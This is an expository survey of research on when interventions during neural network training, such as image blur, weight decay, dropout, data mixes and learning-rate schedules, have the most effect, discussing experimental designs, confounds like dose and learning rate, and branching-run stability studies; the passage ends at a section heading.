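# When interventions during neural network training are most effective: experiments, learning dynamics and theory

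## Training runs, interventions and how timing is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Starting from random weights, a program feeds examples through the network, measures the error of its outputs, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The people running this process often intervene partway through, for example by adding a penalty on large weights, bringing in better data, or making the updates smaller. The effect of an intervention can depend on its timing. Blurred images at the start of a run can leave an image classifier permanently worse, while the same blur late in the run does little. Researchers study when in a run a given intervention has the most effect, and why.

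### The parts of a training run

The measure of error is the loss. For image classifiers, and for language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), the usual choice is the cross-entropy

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for the correct output and $p_w$ for the probability that the network gives it. A confident right answer adds almost nothing to the sum and a confident wrong one adds a lot. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which it rises fastest, so a gradient step moves the weights the other way:

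$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L_{B_t}(w_t).$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch, a small sample of the data, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Most language models use a variant, AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Image classifiers often train for hundreds of epochs and language models for about one.

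The learning rate usually changes over the run. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out one common schedule, warm-up–stable–decay:

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w & t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\max} & T_w < t \le T_s \\ \eta_{\max}\left[(1-\alpha)\frac{T-t}{T-T_s} + \alpha\right] & T_s < t \le T \end{cases}$$

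In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate climbs for $T_w$ steps, stays at its peak until step $T_s$, and then falls linearly to a fraction $\alpha$ of the peak at the last step $T$. In the older cosine schedule, it falls along half a cosine wave as soon as the warm-up ends.

Regularisers are meant to improve results on new examples, sometimes by fitting the training set less closely. Weight decay penalises large weights, by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss or, in AdamW, by multiplying every weight by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ at each step. Data augmentation trains on randomly altered copies of the examples, such as cropped or mirrored images. Dropout switches off a random subset of the network's internal units at each step. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of dropout as discouraging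 co-adaptation, where units come to work only in combination with particular others.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six open models. For the model with about 7 billion weights, pretraining, the long first phase on broad data, took 1.1 million steps. Each batch held 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the phase covered about 22 trillion tokens. The learning rate climbed to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ over the first 3,000 steps and stayed there. The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, about every 250 steps, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Checkpoints are important for research on timing because researchers can use them to examine the network at an earlier point or restart the run from there with something changed.

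After pretraining, the same model went through 95,500 steps of midtraining on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. It then went through post-training, the final phase, which shapes behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Developers use the word "midtraining" loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general data and is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

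### Three ways to test timing

The idea that timing might be decisive comes from studies of animal vision. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived kittens of sight in one eye and found that the loss could be permanent if it came early enough in life. Researchers named such a stretch of development a critical period, and found another in how birds learn song. In humans, eye defects left uncorrected during the critical period give about one adult in fifty amblyopia, reduced sharpness of vision in one eye. Later experimenters varied the age at which a kitten regained the use of the eye, or covered the eye for only 10 to 12 days at different ages. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) applied both designs to artificial networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, using blurred images in place of a covered eye.

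An intervention, in what follows, is any deliberate change to the data, the regularisation or the optimiser settings for all or part of a run. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, used every standard design for testing its timing on the same image classifiers, in runs of 200 epochs, or roughly 78,000 steps:

- Varying the end. Weight decay or data augmentation is on from the start, and each run switches it off at a different epoch. This tells how long the intervention has to last before its effect stays.
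- Varying the onset. Each run begins without the regulariser and switches it on at a different epoch, which tells how late is too late.
- The window sweep. The regulariser is on for 50 epochs only, and each run places those 50 epochs somewhere else.

The window sweep is the most direct of these, since it measures what one stretch of training contributes by itself. It also keeps the dose, the total amount of the intervention, constant. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) applied it to language models in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. For each learning rate schedule, they trained ten models on 50 billion tokens each, and every model received 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run.

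Testing an intervention at several points in training is expensive because each placement needs its own run. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model built on a small budget, says its one pretraining run cost about 4,765 dollars in computing credits. Testing ten placements would have cost ten times that, and commercial models are far larger. Window sweeps in language modelling therefore tend to use small models, and developers of large ones mostly learn about timing from single runs.

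### Dose, learning rate and what comes afterwards

Experiments that vary the onset of an intervention are easy to misinterpret. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the intervention stays on once it starts. Starting at 20% of the run gives 80,000 steps of intervention, while starting at 60% gives 40,000. If the earlier start works better, the cause could be the earlier timing or the doubled duration, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

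The gap is wider after accounting for the learning rate. The table uses the sum of the learning rates over all steps when the intervention is on, for a learning rate that falls linearly from its peak to zero with no warm-up.

| Onset | Steps with the intervention | Share of the run's summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 80,000 | 64% |
| 60% | 40,000 | 16% |

Measured this way, the 20% start has four times the dose of the 60% start, so counting steps can understate the difference. The sum is only a rough guide to how far the weights move, since gradients also change in size and AdamW rescales them.

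*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) illustrates the dose problem. Sam, Goyal and colleagues introduced safety-related data after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run, leaving 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of training with the new data in the mix. They note that the amount of this data varies with the start time. If more of the data is never harmful, dose cannot explain better results from a later start, because the later start used less of it. Better results from an earlier start are much weaker evidence about timing, because the larger dose could explain them.

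One remedy is to make the special data a larger share of each batch when it starts later. In the run of 100,000 steps, a 10% share from the 20% mark gives the same total as a 20% share from the 60% mark. But a larger share for a shorter time may have a different effect from a smaller share for longer, so Liu, Neubig and Xiong varied both the start and the share in a grid when they moved code into pretraining.

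Even when doses are equal, the learning rate can differ between early and late windows. With the same linear decay, a window of 10,000 steps that begins at 10% of the run has an average learning rate of 85% of the peak, and one that begins at 80% has an average of 15%. Data near the end therefore produces smaller updates. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes this as a practical problem. Its developers wanted to save their best examples for last, when the decaying schedule would have reduced their effect, so they resumed from a late checkpoint at a constant learning rate and averaged six checkpoints from the continuation.

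The effect of a late intervention can depend on the learning-rate schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested small language models under two schedules, raising the share of curated data over the final 10% of training. With warmup-stable-decay, the extra curated data gave the best benchmark score of the four configurations, 38.10. With the cosine schedule, the same change at the same time slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that a model needs time to adapt to new data and that the learning rate at the end of the cosine curve is too low for that. (A cosine curve that ends at a tenth of its peak averages about 11% of the peak over the last tenth of the run.) The deficit under cosine was small, though, and confirming it would take repeated runs.

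These causes are hard to separate in ordinary training runs because developers tend to change many things at once. At step 82,970 of the Agaram run, the learning rate began to fall, the data mix went from 63 datasets to 27, and the length of text that the model processes at once doubled to 8,192 tokens. The training loss dropped, but *Agaram 2.5B* acknowledges that the loss curve does not show how much each change contributed. By contrast, *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) inserts a block of abstract training data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining. The block has its own optimiser, and the main schedule pauses until the block ends, so the main learning rate does not determine how strongly the inserted data affects the model.

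Pausing cannot equalise the amount of training that follows an intervention. Later updates may overwrite its effects, and weight decay steadily shrinks the contribution of earlier updates. In a run of fixed length, moving a window of fixed length also changes how much training comes after it, so experimenters can hold either the total length or the later training constant, but not both. When Achille and colleagues removed the blur at different epochs, they gave every network 160 further epochs of clean images, which equalised the recovery time but let the total length vary. Golatkar and colleagues kept the total at 200 epochs, adding 50 only when the regulariser was introduced so late that the network might not have converged. Both choices are valid, but in a run of fixed length, late windows may have an advantage only because less training follows them.

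### When to measure

An experimenter can measure the result right after the intervention, at the end of the run, or after the network has trained on something else. The best time to intervene may depend on which of these is used. For example, a test at the end of a run will favour data from the last tenth of the run because the network trained on it most recently, but that advantage may not last through the next phase of training.

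Yano and colleagues found a similar reversal for learning rate decay itself. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights under several schedules, including one without decay, then fine-tuned each model on the same instruction data at its own best learning rate. At the end of pretraining, the 8-billion model without decay had a loss 0.127 higher than that of the best decaying schedule, and it scored 0.8 points lower on benchmarks than the best of them. After fine-tuning, it led by 1.1 points. The smaller model showed the same reversal, but its lead was only 0.3 points. The averages before and after fine-tuning come from different benchmarks, which could account for some of the reversal.

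Feng and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by measuring the same loss on the same kind of text at both moments. They studied early exposure, which means mixing some of the later post-training data into pretraining. Their first experiment added early exposure to full post-training, so, as they point out, the result could not separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of data. They then held the amount fixed by training each model once on a collection of text about music, with a fraction of it in pretraining and the rest in a dedicated phase afterwards. Right after that phase, the models that had seen no music text in pretraining had the lowest loss on music. The team then fine-tuned every model on chemistry and measured the loss on music again (the retained loss). This time the models with some early exposure did better, so the best allocation of the data depended on when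 the loss was measured.

### Why the path can matter

In some problems, a temporary intervention does not change the final loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss has no separate valleys, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the same minimum value from any starting point and by any route. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses. An intervention that ends early can speed up or slow down their training, but the loss after convergence is the same as it would have been without it. If the loss includes a weight penalty, the minimum is also unique, so the final weights are the same too. As Golatkar and colleagues stress, a regulariser in a convex problem can affect the result only by changing the loss surface in force at the end of training.

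The loss of a deep network, one with many layers, is not convex. It has many minima, and two that fit the training data equally well can perform differently on new examples. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) tested both deep networks and logistic regression, whose loss is convex. They trained each model on a random half of an image dataset until convergence, then on all of it, and compared the outcome with a fresh start on all of it. An 18-layer network reached 56.2% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images from a fresh start but 51.7% when trained on half the data first, although it fitted the training data just as well. Logistic regression reached 40.5% and 39.6%, a difference that Ash and Adams do not count as significant. Some settings closed the gap for the deep network, but those runs took about as long as starting afresh, and their final weights had little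 correlation with the weights from the first half.

Training on random labels first is a harsher start and does more damage. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained a network of the same type on CIFAR-10 with random labels and then with the correct ones. This network and one with a normal start both reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but test accuracy was 56.0% after the random-label start and 84.8% after the normal one. With data augmentation and weight decay, the test accuracies were nearly equal, at 94.2% and 94.7%. The path training takes can therefore determine the result in a deep network, but whether it does depends on the rest of the recipe, and a standard recipe already includes much of what prevents the damage.

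Model size also seems to matter. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) repeated the random-label start with simple networks of increasing width, and the lasting damage shrank to almost nothing in the widest. The damage persisted in language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights, with training data increased alongside model size. Models that spent the first half of the run on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended with a higher loss on English than models that began with English. However, the English-first models also had more English training overall, because they trained on it in both halves of the run, while the others did so mainly in the second. This could explain the difference, but Harwani and Zheng observe that each half was largely long enough for convergence, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out.

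## Image classifiers impaired or regularised for part of training

### Blurred images

Achille and colleagues ran most of their experiments on All-CNN, a nine-layer convolutional network, which they trained to sort the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they blurred the training images for the first $t_0$ epochs by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail. They then trained each network on sharp images for 160 more epochs.

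The network recovered if the blur ended soon enough, but if it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy fell well below that of a network trained only on sharp images. In the worst case, the error rate was three times as high. When 40 epochs of blur were applied starting at different points in training, the damage was greatest if the blur began around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when test accuracy normally rises fast. The same amount of blur did little or no harm once accuracy had levelled off.

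Training first on upside-down images or with swapped class labels caused no lasting harm, and the networks quickly caught up once the deficit ended. Replacing the images with random noise did cause lasting harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues explain these differences by what the network learns during the deficit. From blurred images it learns that pictures have no fine structure, so its first-layer filters become smooth, and they stay smooth if the blur ends late. It learns nothing about pictures from noise, right or wrong. Flipping an image preserves its fine detail, and swapped labels require changes only near the output.

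The effect also appeared in ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network with shortcuts between layers), in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and with the Adam optimiser. It was stronger in deeper networks, which the mathematics of deep linear networks helps to explain.

A simpler explanation for part of the damage is that the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch. When the blur ended at epoch 100, the rate was below 5% of its initial value, so the next 160 epochs of sharp images could change the weights far less than 160 epochs at the start. Achille and colleagues tested this with a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one. But they fixed the rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value for All-CNN, which may have been too low for the network to recover.

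Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and found the same drop in accuracy. Returning the learning rate to its initial value of 0.1 when the blur ended almost eliminated the drop. Smaller restart values helped less, and restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs made the drop larger, because the ordinary schedule would still have been at about 0.05 or 0.03 respectively. A larger learning rate therefore undoes most of the damage, although Achille and colleagues' conclusion that no amount of further training could undo it may hold for the schedules they used.

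The damage also depends on how severe the deficit is. To match the original blur, Pawlak had to extend a standard scale of image corruptions from its top level of 5 to level 9. At level 5, changes in brightness or colour saturation had no lasting effect. Gaussian blur and fog lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while pixelation, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise lowered it more.

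### Starting with part of the data

Clean images can do similar harm if there are too few of them at first. Ash and Adams trained networks on half the data before training on all of it, a practice known as warm-starting, and a few epochs on the half-set were enough to lower accuracy. With the Adam optimiser, ResNet-18 reached 78.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a fresh start and 74.4% after a warm one. When new images arrived 1,000 at a time and training always continued from the previous weights, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

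Ordinary regularisation does not close this gap. Ash and Adams tried weight penalties, adversarial training and a penalty on overconfident predictions. These helped, but a fresh start with the same regularisation still did better. The lack of data augmentation in their experiments might have mattered, but *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports a gap even with augmentation. In a harsher test in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), ResNet-18 first trained for 1,000 epochs on 10% of the data. Dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 points after this warm start and by 10.1 points after a fresh start, so it narrowed the gap by only 0.8 points.

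Ash and Adams traced the problem to unequal gradients. A network that already fits the old images gets very small gradients from them and large ones from the new images, so the second round of training does not resemble training from scratch. Their remedy, shrink-and-perturb, changes every weight before the new data arrive:

$$w \leftarrow s\,w + \varepsilon, \qquad 0 < s < 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small random number. In a simple network with $L$ layers, ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and no constant terms, shrinking the weights multiplies the output scores by $s^L$. With five layers and $s = 0.6$, the scores fall to about 8% of their former size. The highest-scoring class stays the same, but the network becomes far less confident, so even familiar images produce sizeable gradients again. When the images arrived in batches of 1,000, $s = 0.6$ gave the same accuracy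 as starting afresh each time, and training was much faster.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, treat warm-starting and critical periods as a single phenomenon, which they call primacy bias. They attribute it to a low effective learning rate, which for plain gradient descent is

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

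In many networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant barely changes the output, so a step of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. Weights tend to grow during training, which lowers the effective learning rate even if the nominal rate $\eta$ stays the same. Lyle and colleagues trained networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for 70 epochs on all of it. When they held the size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again for the second round, all three groups of networks reached the same final accuracy. Raising the learning rate without controlling the size of the weights worked less well.

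Pawlak also removed the warm-start gap completely by resetting the learning rate after a first round of training on only 1,000 images. So the early damage is reversible, at least on CIFAR-10. But the networks may recover largely by forgetting what they learned in the first round, as Ash and Adams's best warm-started networks seemed to.

All these experiments switch the data abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn something new, is less of a problem when the data change gradually. The lasting effect of early training may therefore depend partly on how suddenly the data change afterwards.

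### Weight decay and augmentation

Golatkar and colleagues treated the absence of a regulariser as another kind of deficit. With weight decay throughout, ResNet-18 reached a test error of about 5% on CIFAR-10. Stopping weight decay at epoch 100 made no measurable difference, and All-CNN improved when weight decay stopped at epoch 75. Starting it at epoch 50 gave an error of about 7%, and starting later was no better than leaving it out. The window sweep showed the same pattern. The last column of the table gives the summed learning rate in each window, calculated from their schedule, as a measure of dose.

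| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy over none | Summed learning rate, relative to the first window |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points | 100% |
| 25–75 | 1.39 points | 47% |
| 50–100 | 0.24 points | 22% |

Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay works by steering the early phase of training into a region with many good solutions. This contradicts the textbook account, in which weight decay changes the loss surface so that training settles in a minimum with smaller weights. They compared a run that had weight decay for only the first 100 epochs, then converged on the plain loss, with a run that added weight decay at epoch 50 and converged on the penalised loss. If the final loss surface determined accuracy, the second run should do better, but its error was 7%, against 5% for the first. Switching weight decay on or off later in training still changes the overall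 size of the weights but hardly affects accuracy.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Golatkar and colleagues, one reviewer raised two objections to this reading. The first was that the network may already be close to its final solution by epoch 100, with weights so small that the penalty has little effect. If the valley is flat, the weights can then drift within it without much significance. The second was that the late-start runs may not have converged, because their weights were still shrinking when training ended. The reviewer also thought CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were too similar to establish a general phenomenon. Another reviewer noted that the reply to the reviews added results on ImageNet, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and with Mixup, which blends pairs of images, and was satisfied.

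The learning rate schedule strengthens the first reviewer's case. Each step of weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which again fell by 3% per epoch. Weight decay that starts at epoch 50 covers three quarters of the run but delivers only about 22% of the total shrinkage. Less than 5% remains after epoch 100, so it is unsurprising that removing weight decay then makes no difference. The amount of shrinkage alone does not exactly explain the window sweep, since the middle window keeps 72% of the gain with 47% of the shrinkage and the last keeps 13% with 22%. Timing may also have a real effect, but this experiment cannot measure its size.

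A constant learning rate would separate the two explanations. Golatkar and colleagues tried one, again at 0.001, but the test error was almost twice as high as with the decaying schedules, and they call the result inconclusive. They also repeated the experiment with a rate that fell tenfold every 60 epochs and saw the same pattern, but this schedule also concentrates the dose at the start.

Unlike weight decay, fifty epochs of data augmentation with random crops and mirrored images helped about equally whenever they were applied during training. In networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, the middle epochs were the most sensitive. A late intervention can therefore still work at a low learning rate, which suggests that the steep decline for weight decay is at least partly due to weight decay itself.

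### Fisher information as a marker

Both groups looked for a quantity, measurable during training, that would reveal when a network is sensitive. They chose the Fisher information, which describes how strongly the network's predictions react to small changes in its weights. If the weights move by $\delta w$, the average change in the predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

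$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{w+\delta w}\,\Vert\,p_w\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta w^{\top} F\,\delta w,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they tracked its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\operatorname{tr}F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y\mid x)}\,\lVert\nabla_w \log p_w(y\mid x)\rVert^2.$$

The label $y$ comes from the network's own predictions rather than from the dataset. The trace also approximates the curvature of the loss surface.

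In a network trained on sharp images, Achille and colleagues saw the trace rise steeply in the first epochs and fall once test accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same time. They suggest that a network first crosses narrow, strongly curved passages in the loss surface and then enters a wide valley, which it cannot leave if the data change. However, both curves have a single early peak, and a formula with three adjustable constants was used to align them. Many things happen early in training, and any quantity that peaks then would match about as well. In this comparison, they did not change the trace to test whether sensitivity changed with it.

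The later results also conflict on whether a high early trace goes with better or worse accuracy. Blur raised the trace and lowered accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues found that weight decay raised the early peak and improved accuracy. Across their ResNet-18 runs, the correlation with test accuracy was 0.92 for the peak trace and 0.29 for the final trace. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) compared runs with different learning rates, some on ImageNet, and found that a high early trace went with worse accuracy. A developer therefore cannot judge from a high early trace alone whether training is going well.

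Jastrzębski and colleagues intervened by adding a penalty to the loss that keeps the trace of the Fisher information matrix low. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate well below the best one, which cut test accuracy from 76.9% to 71.3%. Adding the penalty raised it to 79.7%. When they varied the epoch at which the penalty began, only early starts made up for the low learning rate. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that Fisher information itself is the cause. A penalty on gradients computed with random labels worked just as well on this network, at 79.8%, so the benefit may come from keeping gradients small early in training.

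### Dropout early or late

The best time to apply dropout depends on the size of the model. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Small networks have trouble fitting that many images, and ordinary dropout makes this worse. ViT-T, a small vision transformer, reached 73.9% accuracy without dropout and 67.9% with dropout throughout training. With dropout only in an early phase, it reached 74.3%, and its final training loss was also lower than without dropout. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but it is an average over three runs, and several other small networks showed similar gains.

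Their explanation concerns the direction of the updates. The gradient $g$ of a single batch points somewhat away from the gradient $\hat g$ of the whole training set. They measured the average error over a set $G$ of batch gradients as

$$\mathrm{GDE} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac12\left(1-\frac{\langle g,\hat g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\hat g\rVert}\right),$$

which is 0 when every batch points the right way and 1 when every batch points the opposite way. For about the first 1,000 steps, dropout made this error smaller, and after that it made it larger. The explanation predicts that early dropout should help less with large batches, whose gradients are already close to $\hat g$, and the benefit did disappear at a batch size of 8,192. But the exact cut-off hardly mattered. In runs of 600 epochs, dropout helped whether it ended after 5 epochs or after 300, even though 1,000 steps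 took only three or four epochs. The network apparently recovers from hundreds of epochs of unhelpful dropout as long as enough training follows. Lowering the dropout rate gradually over the whole run gave 74.7%, compared with 76.3% for no dropout and 76.7% for early dropout under the same recipe.

Larger networks overfit, and they benefit from late regularisation instead of early. Early dropout did not improve ViT-B, a larger transformer of the same family. These networks normally train with stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random. Leaving it out for the first 50 epochs and using it for the rest raised the accuracy of ViT-B from 81.6% to 82.3%, and that of Mixer-B, another large network, from 78.0% to 78.6%. The late schedule used less regularisation in total, so a greater amount cannot explain the gain. Weight decay, by contrast, contributed most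 during the first 50 epochs.

### Cutting costs after the critical period

If a costly part of the recipe matters only at first, developers can save money by stopping it. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, propose a way to find the right moment during a single run. They compare the current weights $w_i$ with the initial weights $w_0$ through the cosine distance

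$$d_i = 1-\frac{w_0\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_0\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert}.$$

This distance grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Fukase and colleagues plot it against the epoch, divide each axis by its maximum value and fit a straight line to five epochs at a time. When the line becomes flatter than 45 degrees, they declare the critical period over.

The slower recipe in their experiments trains the network on three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch instead of one. To check the rule, they trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tried every possible epoch for the switch from three copies to one, which gave 200 outcomes. They judged epoch 24 the best compromise between accuracy and training time, and the 45-degree rule gave the same epoch. With a 50-layer ResNet on five datasets, the rule cut training time by 49% to 66%. Accuracy fell by 2.36 points on CIFAR-100, 0.32 on CIFAR-10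 and 0.20 on TinyImageNet, and rose by 0.34 on ImageNet30 and 1.02 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from dropping the extra copies early, however the developer chose the epoch. A 200-epoch run that drops from three copies to one at epoch 24 processes 59% fewer images than a run that keeps all three. There was also little accuracy to lose, since three copies improved the 32-layer network by only about one point over one copy. Cropping, flipping and similar changes continued to the end, so the experiment varied the number of images per epoch rather than whether augmentation was used. A stronger test would give other runs the same number of extra copies later in training. The 45-degree threshold came from initial experiments, and because the epoch axis is scaled to the planned length of the run, the same curve would cross the threshold later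 in a longer run.

In another experiment, Fukase and colleagues trained on a random 1% of the data per epoch after the critical period. Returning to the full augmented data for only the last epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 points on CIFAR-100.

### How far "early matters most" holds

People often summarise this research as "early matters most". That fits some interventions in some networks:

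| Intervention | Most effective timing | Networks and data | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe blur (Achille and colleagues) | Early, with a peak around epoch 30 | Small networks, CIFAR-10 | 160 epochs after the blur |
| Weight decay (Golatkar and colleagues) | First 50 to 75 epochs | ResNet-18 and All-CNN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 200 epochs |
| Crops and mirrored images (Golatkar and colleagues) | About equal throughout | The same | 200 epochs |
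| Dropout (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | Early | Small networks, ImageNet | 300 or 600 epochs |
| Stochastic depth (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | After the first 50 epochs | Larger networks, ImageNet | 300 epochs |

"Early" also refers to very different lengths of time. For weight decay, it means about the first quarter of training or more, while the proposed mechanism for early dropout operates for about 1% of training. All of these networks trained for hundreds of epochs. Language models train for about one epoch, which leaves less overfitting for regularisers to prevent.

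Early dropout has given mixed results in language models. The *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) found a weak benefit in small language models when the dropout rate fell linearly early in training, but also found evidence against the published explanation of why early dropout helps. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) used dropout for the first 35% of pretraining in BERT-base and in two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, and all three did worse than without dropout. The dropout may have lasted too long or been too strong, although the small image networks tolerated early dropout for half the run.

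## Branching and perturbing a run to find when its outcome is fixed

The blur and weight-decay experiments changed part of a run and measured the final accuracy. To find when a run settles on one solution, researchers copy a partly trained network, train the copies separately and check whether they end up in the same region of the loss surface.

### Splitting a run in two

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the standard design:

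1. Train one network for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies and train each to the end with its own random data order.
3. Blend the two sets of final weights in varying proportions, from all of one copy to all of the other, and measure the error of each blend.

With $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the final weights and $E$ for the error, the height of the barrier between the copies is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} E\big(\alpha w_A+(1-\alpha)w_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(w_A)+E(w_B)\big).$$

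If both copies lie in the same valley, every blend works about as well as the copies do, a property called linear mode connectivity. If a barrier separates them, the blends in the middle perform much worse. The team counted a network as stable from step $k$ if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

| Network and data | Stable from | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | The start | 0% |
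| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested this by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, and it made little difference. The pattern therefore depends on the state of the network at the split.

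*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and again the loss along the line between the two copies was lower when they split later. It also measured the curvature along this line, which can rise between the copies even where the loss is flat. Training noise tends to push the weights away from regions of high curvature, so two copies can stay apart even without a loss barrier between them.

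### Perturbing the weights

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, damaged the weights at a chosen step to see how training had changed the network by then. They used pruned networks because such damage shows up more clearly in them. To make one, they trained ResNet-20 to the end, deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, returned the rest to their values at step $k$, and repeated. With $k=500$, a network with 16.8% of its weights could match the full one. Values of $k$ above 2,000 brought no further gain.

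Shuffling the step-500 weights within each layer removed the pruned network's advantage over training from its original random weights, so the early steps do more than give each layer a suitable spread of values. At step 500 the networks withstood random noise of 0.5 to 1 times the spread of the initial weights, and at step 2,000 they withstood 1 to 2 times.

They also tried to reach the same state with poorer data. Training on blurred images with correct labels worked, and so did training the network to predict how far an image had been rotated, which needs no labels. But each took 40 epochs to do what ordinary training does in 1.25. Random labels did not work. Training on blurred images for long enough also does lasting harm.

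A weakness of the branching design is that the copies receive different data from the split to the end, so the barrier reflects disturbances throughout that time. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of one copy once and then trained both copies with identical data, augmentation and computation, so any difference at the end must have grown from that change.

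Changing a single weight of ResNet-20 at the start sent the two copies into different regions. The same small perturbations had much less effect after only 0.5% of the run, while the learning rate was still warming up. Halfway through, only a perturbation of about 10% of the initial weight scale still produced a barrier. Stability kept increasing throughout training, so the step at which the outcome becomes fixed depends on the size of the disturbance. The 3% for ResNet-20 in the table applies to the disturbance from a new data order.

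A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function but have their units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues found that matching up the units of the two copies did not shrink the barriers, but they could not rule out that a better matching exists.

A tenfold longer warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Even the wide network with the long warm-up remained sensitive at the very start.

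Pretrained networks are far more stable, but more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model MultiBERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. More pretraining similarly reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. Both models were more sensitive to perturbations at the start of fine-tuning than to later ones.

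### Single examples and random seeds in language models

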